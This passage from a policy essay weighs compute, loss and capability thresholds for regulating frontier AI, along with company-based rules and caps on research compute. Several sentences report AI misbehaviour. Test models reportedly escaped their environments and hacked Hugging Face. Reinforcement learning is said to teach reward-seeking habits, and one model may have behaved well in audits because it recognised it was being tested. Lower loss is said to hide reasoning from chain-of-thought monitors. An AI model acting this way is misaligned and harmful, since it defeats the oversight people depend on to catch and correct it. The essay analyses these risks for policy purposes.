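$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

The same fall takes about three and a half years at the 1.9-fold yearly gain implied by Patel and Han's results for data and recipes together, and more than ten years with their recipe gains alone. The sixfold estimate is more relevant here because it includes later training, but it averages many tests, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall much faster or more slowly.

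### The dispute over $10^{25}$

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would use the lower threshold, treating models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP as frontier models. The bill began circulating in Congress in the fall of 2026. The disclosure gives Anthropic an argument for this threshold, since a federal threshold of $10^{26}$ would miss most of its own recent models. A federal threshold would probably affect California too, because SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to follow a federal definition as far as it suits the state law's purposes.

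David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the proposal. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, he added that $10^{25}$ FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly $10^{27}$ associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Compliance costs would then fall hardest on smaller developers and give large laboratories an advantage.

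The argument about fixed costs is sound but incomplete. If a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of $10^{27}$ about $1.4 billion. A $1 million compliance bill would add 7% to the cost of the smaller run but less than 0.1% to that of the larger one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

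Kaplan's disclosure, published four days after Sacks's remarks, weakens the other half of the argument. If most of Anthropic's models from 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, not a hundred times. If they used "considerably less", a developer at $10^{25}$ FLOP might be fairly close to the frontier.

Forecasts give some support to Sacks's "eventually". Rijo reports that Epoch AI knew of 33 models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP, from 12 developers, in June 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above that line by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above $10^{26}$. They also expect the number of models added to grow each year. Even with hundreds of models above the line, a threshold would be far from covering most of Silicon Valley, where the typical AI company builds products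 on models that someone else has trained. How many such companies a law covers depends on how it treats modified models. If a company inherits the compute of any model it fine-tunes, a start-up with a few chips could count as a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule and California's requirement that the developer itself has used the compute both avoid this.

A revenue test would answer much of Sacks's objection. A lower compute threshold, combined with SB 53's $500 million revenue test, would cover more models from large companies while leaving small companies with light duties or none. The remaining disagreement would be about well-funded start-ups with little revenue, whose models may be as risky as a large company's.

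Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't fix every gap, however. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days and that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting. That threshold concerns the kind of incident, not the amount of compute. OpenAI therefore proposes extending the law to models still in training or testing, and requiring developers to monitor them for such break-ins.

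### Lower it, raise it or keep updating it?

Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but legislators would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, catching every model as capable as one that took $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 would require a threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ by 2029. A run of that size would cost about $640,000 on the assumptions above. A year later, the threshold would be $7.7 \times 10^{22}$, below the level at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose. Well before then, the law would cover university projects, and regulators would no longer have only a few models to examine.

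Others would raise the threshold. If the aim is to monitor only frontier models, a fixed threshold catches too many models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning consider a relative threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a relative threshold works badly if compute is a poor guide to ability. If the largest run in 2026 used $10^{27}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $10^{26}$, and most of that year's Claude models would again fall below it. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret.

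Regular reviews let legislators respond to evidence instead of committing to a formula. California's yearly review is sensible in principle, and the Department of Technology's first report is due less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure. But the department stopped taking public input in June, and the Legislature still has to pass any change. If that takes a year, there may have been another sixfold gain by then. The EU can move faster because the Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. However, fast changes make planning harder for developers, who prepare large runs many months ahead and need to know which rules will apply when a run ends. A regulator could give notice of each change, but the notice period would add to the delay.

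It may be better to set a low threshold and require very little of developers who cross it. A developer that crosses $10^{25}$ FLOP could send the regulator a short notice with the model's size, compute and basic test results. Nothing else would be required automatically. That would keep costs down for small developers while regulators learned which efficient models deserved attention. This is close to Heim and Koessler's original idea of a first filter, but it depends on someone reading the notices and knowing how to judge them.

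### Rules for companies instead of models

Another option is to regulate the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A company that spends billions of dollars on research would have to manage risks across all its models, including unreleased ones, and would still be covered if it adopted a more efficient training recipe. The rule would treat Anthropic the same whether training Fable took $9 \times 10^{25}$ or $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. It would also cover new rounds of reinforcement learning on an old base model.

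SB 53 already bases some duties on a company's revenue, but only if the company also meets its compute test. A large company whose models all stay below $10^{26}$ FLOP has no duties under the law. Legislators could close this gap by letting either test suffice, but the revenue test alone would cover supermarkets and oil companies, so they would need a measure tied to AI.

Revenue is a poor measure anyway. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would count as small, and SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can stay under the line for months after it has become large. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists broader signs of size:

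- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or an updated number
- more than 500 employees working on AI

It also requires the company to control AI systems that meet a separate capability test. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's lawmakers, describes a similar proposal in which a new state commission would define the capability threshold. A capability test would exempt a large company with only ordinary models, but it again requires measuring what a model can do.

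*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was skeptical of thresholds based on company size alone. A large company may use AI only for harmless purposes, while a small one may build something dangerous. The second case becomes more likely as training recipes improve. Magic reports that it matched a leading open base model for around $500,000. A company that small would fall below every threshold on the list. Company-based rules therefore work better for risks that first appear at the frontier than for risks that have spread to many developers.

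California may soon drop the size filter for some duties. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office, recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of development. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on the recommendations, starting in January. Standards for all companies would remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold, but they would also strengthen Sacks's objection unless the standards for small companies were very light. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to apply SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

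### Naming models one at a time

The European Commission can also designate individual models as having systemic risk, however little compute they used, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The AI Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could designate the efficient model in the first example, which used $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, if tests showed that it was as capable as models above the threshold.

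Designation is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at a small model with unusual abilities, but it is slow, because the Commission has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend its decision. Most of that evidence will appear after release, which is too late for an open model. The developer also can't know in advance whether its model will be designated, so designation lacks the main advantage of a compute threshold.

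It also depends on the quality of the tests, since benchmark scores with default settings can miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. The scientific panel could reduce this risk by fine-tuning promising open models itself. That would take computing power and expert staff, but a compute threshold could help the panel choose which models to try first.

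## Would limits on loss or measured capability work better?

A limit on pretraining loss would catch gains from a more efficient optimizer, which a FLOP threshold misses, but not gains from a better reinforcement-learning recipe. A limit on measured capability could catch both, but only once the model exists. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how important loss should be in deciding when developers slow down.

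### OpenAI's proposal

In the post that contained OpenAI's loss record, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The proposal does not include a number for the first limit.

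Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the later stages as ways of harnessing it. On this view, new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a falling loss can be an early sign of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the loss levels he has in mind. OpenAI's models could hold fluent conversations at a loss of about 0.99 and do useful step-by-step reasoning at 0.91. Below 0.8, they developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.

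Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. In a comment quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers can therefore use the record to decide when to test more carefully, but not what to test for.

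OpenAI may reach that range soon, since its best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the rate before 2026, it would take almost a year and a half.

### What loss adds to a FLOP count

A FLOP count measures the compute used in training. Loss measures part of the result, so it can reflect improvements that a FLOP count misses. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, for example, Muon reached a lower loss than Adam with the same estimated compute. Loss also falls when a developer finds better data or a more efficient architecture.

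These gains could eventually make FLOP limits on single training runs ineffective. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in any single run, even with no limits on its research.

Developers can also track loss throughout pretraining, before they can apply ordinary benchmarks, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. They have a final figure before reinforcement learning begins. But much of the fall in loss comes while the learning rate decays, a phase that took up only the last 4% of training for the LLM-jp-4 models. A developer would have to forecast the final loss to avoid crossing a limit after using nearly all the compute.

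There is some evidence that models with equal loss have equal ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du (2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, did equally well on various tasks when their losses were equal. But these models shared a data source, tokenizer and architecture, and competing companies' models don't share these.

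### Equal loss, unequal scores

In his December 4 reply to OpenAI, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures that 机器之心 reports from the reply. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
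|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared. On OpenAI's scale, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. So a low loss is a reason for caution, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is safe.

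GPT-4.5 is a less convincing example than it seems. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, but didn't train GPT-4.5 this way. With that training, GPT-4.5 might have beaten o3. Its low loss may therefore have been a fair measure of what later training could bring out, which is what a limit on base models is supposed to control. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe, because o3's lead over GPT-4o could come from more compute and more practice tasks as well as better methods.

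Loss and score are more closely related in Anthropic's newer models, but the relationship is still uneven. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, with a loss 0.012 lower. The first gain was four times as large per unit of loss reduction. An internal model from August scored lower than Opus 5.5 (175.8 against 177.4) even though its loss was also lower (0.238 against 0.243).

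### How a capability index works

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that is common in educational testing. It gives each model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. In the standard form, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the available results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that this puts models and benchmarks on one scale without requiring every model to take every test.

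On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, this formula would give GPT-4o a score of 21%, GPT-4.5 43% and o3 71%. A model with an ability of 180 would score 98.2%, and one with 190 would score 99.3%. Those last two scores are nearly the same, so the index needs harder tests as models improve. Good tests are becoming difficult to make in some areas. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

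Companies would also have to agree on one version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organization, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Fable 5.1, for example, scores 174.6 on Anthropic's version but 164 on Epoch's. Outsiders also can't check scores from tests they haven't seen. Scores also depend on the settings used, and Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones.

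A single number can also hide differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score but gets 167 for software engineering. A limit of 165 on the overall score would stop Astra but allow Fable 5.1, the better model at software engineering. A recipe that improved only a dangerous laboratory skill might hardly change the overall score.

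### Two tokenizers, one text

Loss is even harder to compare between companies. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token and would appear closer to a fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that OpenAI's post wasn't a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard.

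One way to adjust is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The factor $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times \text{loss per token}}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-byte file of code:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 1,000 | 1,600 |
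| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total loss | 800 | 800 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The models predict the file equally well, but only model B would have crossed a limit of 0.70 per token. The conversion also stops a developer from evading the limit just by switching to a tokenizer that splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token.

Companies would still have to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors, and a public text could end up in the training data. An independent evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's base model on it. Even then, a model would have an advantage if its training data resembled the collection.

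No one knows the lowest loss that a perfect model could reach, as Pachocki acknowledges, so equal steps in loss may represent very different amounts of progress.

### Can a developer make its loss look worse?

Kaplan also argues that loss would stop being a good measure once it became a limit. A developer could raise its model's measured loss without making the final product worse. It could change how the learning rate decays, add a second training objective, leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

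Yano and colleagues' experiments support this argument, since models trained without learning-rate decay had a higher loss but did better after fine-tuning. A developer could adopt such a recipe for good reasons and, as a side effect, have more room before reaching the limit.

An evaluator could prevent this trick by lowering the learning rate on a copy of the model before measuring its loss, which takes little compute. But that wouldn't help with the other methods, and text diffusion would need a different measure.

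In a reply to Manheim, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that it must be easy to raise perplexity with only a trivial loss of useful ability. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate. Both say that limiting pretraining alone is not enough.

### Would a loss limit encourage riskier training?

Kaplan worries most that developers would respond to a loss limit by training smaller base models and using much more reinforcement learning. They might even move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. A mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers want, and more intensive training strengthens such habits.

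As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that entered later training at the same time. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. 机器之心 gives all four scores for misaligned behavior in automated audits, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This is weak evidence for the claim about risk. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audits. The comparison didn't match the models by capability, either. To test the claim, Anthropic would have to compare a small base model that had a lot of reinforcement learning with an equally capable large one that had less.

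Better pretraining could make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too, and considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

### Limiting research instead of models

Limits on loss and on capability share another weakness, which Stein-Perlman points out. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a limit holds, so progress accumulates behind it. Suppose developers wait for a year at a loss of 0.76 and training becomes three times as efficient in that time. If the lowest possible loss is 0.50 and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ is 0.15, the first run after the limit ends would reach

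$$0.50 + 0.26 \times 3^{-0.15} \approx 0.72$$

with no extra compute. A rival that stole the new methods could make the same jump without waiting.

Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute that companies spend on improving AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how outsiders could check such a limit:

1. The company logs all its computing work, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
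2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and separates capabilities research from other work, using AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one example, a limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. Capabilities research here includes experiments with algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work.

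It is hard to define which activities a limit should cover. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule, but they prefer to exempt some work so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and on serving outside users. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss research that speeds up progress. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company could cheat their basic system by using outside compute or mislabeling research, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

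Some of this information is already available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's agents.

A cap would restrict the search for better recipes, but some discoveries take very little compute. The Muon optimizer set one of the first records in the NanoGPT speedrun, where a run took at most 45 minutes on eight chips, or six chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their work on reinforcement-learning recipes. A cap would hardly have delayed the invention of Muon, but it could have delayed the larger experiments that developers need before they trust a new optimizer in an expensive run.

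### Three recipe changes, four measures

Three changes from earlier experiments show how loss and measured capability differ. Replacing Adam with Muon lowered the loss. In Han and colleagues' long runs, a moderate increase in weight decay made the loss slightly worse but improved the results after fine-tuning. Replacing ordinary GRPO with DAPO raised a mathematics score without changing the pretraining loss, because the base model was the same.

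| Measure | Adam to Muon | More weight decay | GRPO to DAPO | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | No change | No change | Counts only added compute | Before training |
| Pretraining loss | Improves | Gets slightly worse | No change | During pretraining |
| Capability index | Improves if the gain carries over to tasks | Improves if the gain is broad | Improves if the gain is broad | After later training |
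| Research compute | Counts the experiments | Counts the experiments | Counts the experiments | During research |

Only the capability index could measure the benefit of all three changes, but it is available last, when the weights already exist and the developer has to decide whether to use, restrict or delete them. Loss is available early enough to stop a run, but it would not reflect the gain from DAPO and would wrongly indicate that weight decay made the model worse.

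Kaplan therefore suggests that developers keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal links this to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A waiting period would give evaluators time to test the model, but they would still need targeted tests for narrow skills that the index misses.

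Evaluators would also need access to models before release. In August 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which had a loss of 0.248, but the company already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238. Measuring loss only at release would have understated how far its pretraining had come.
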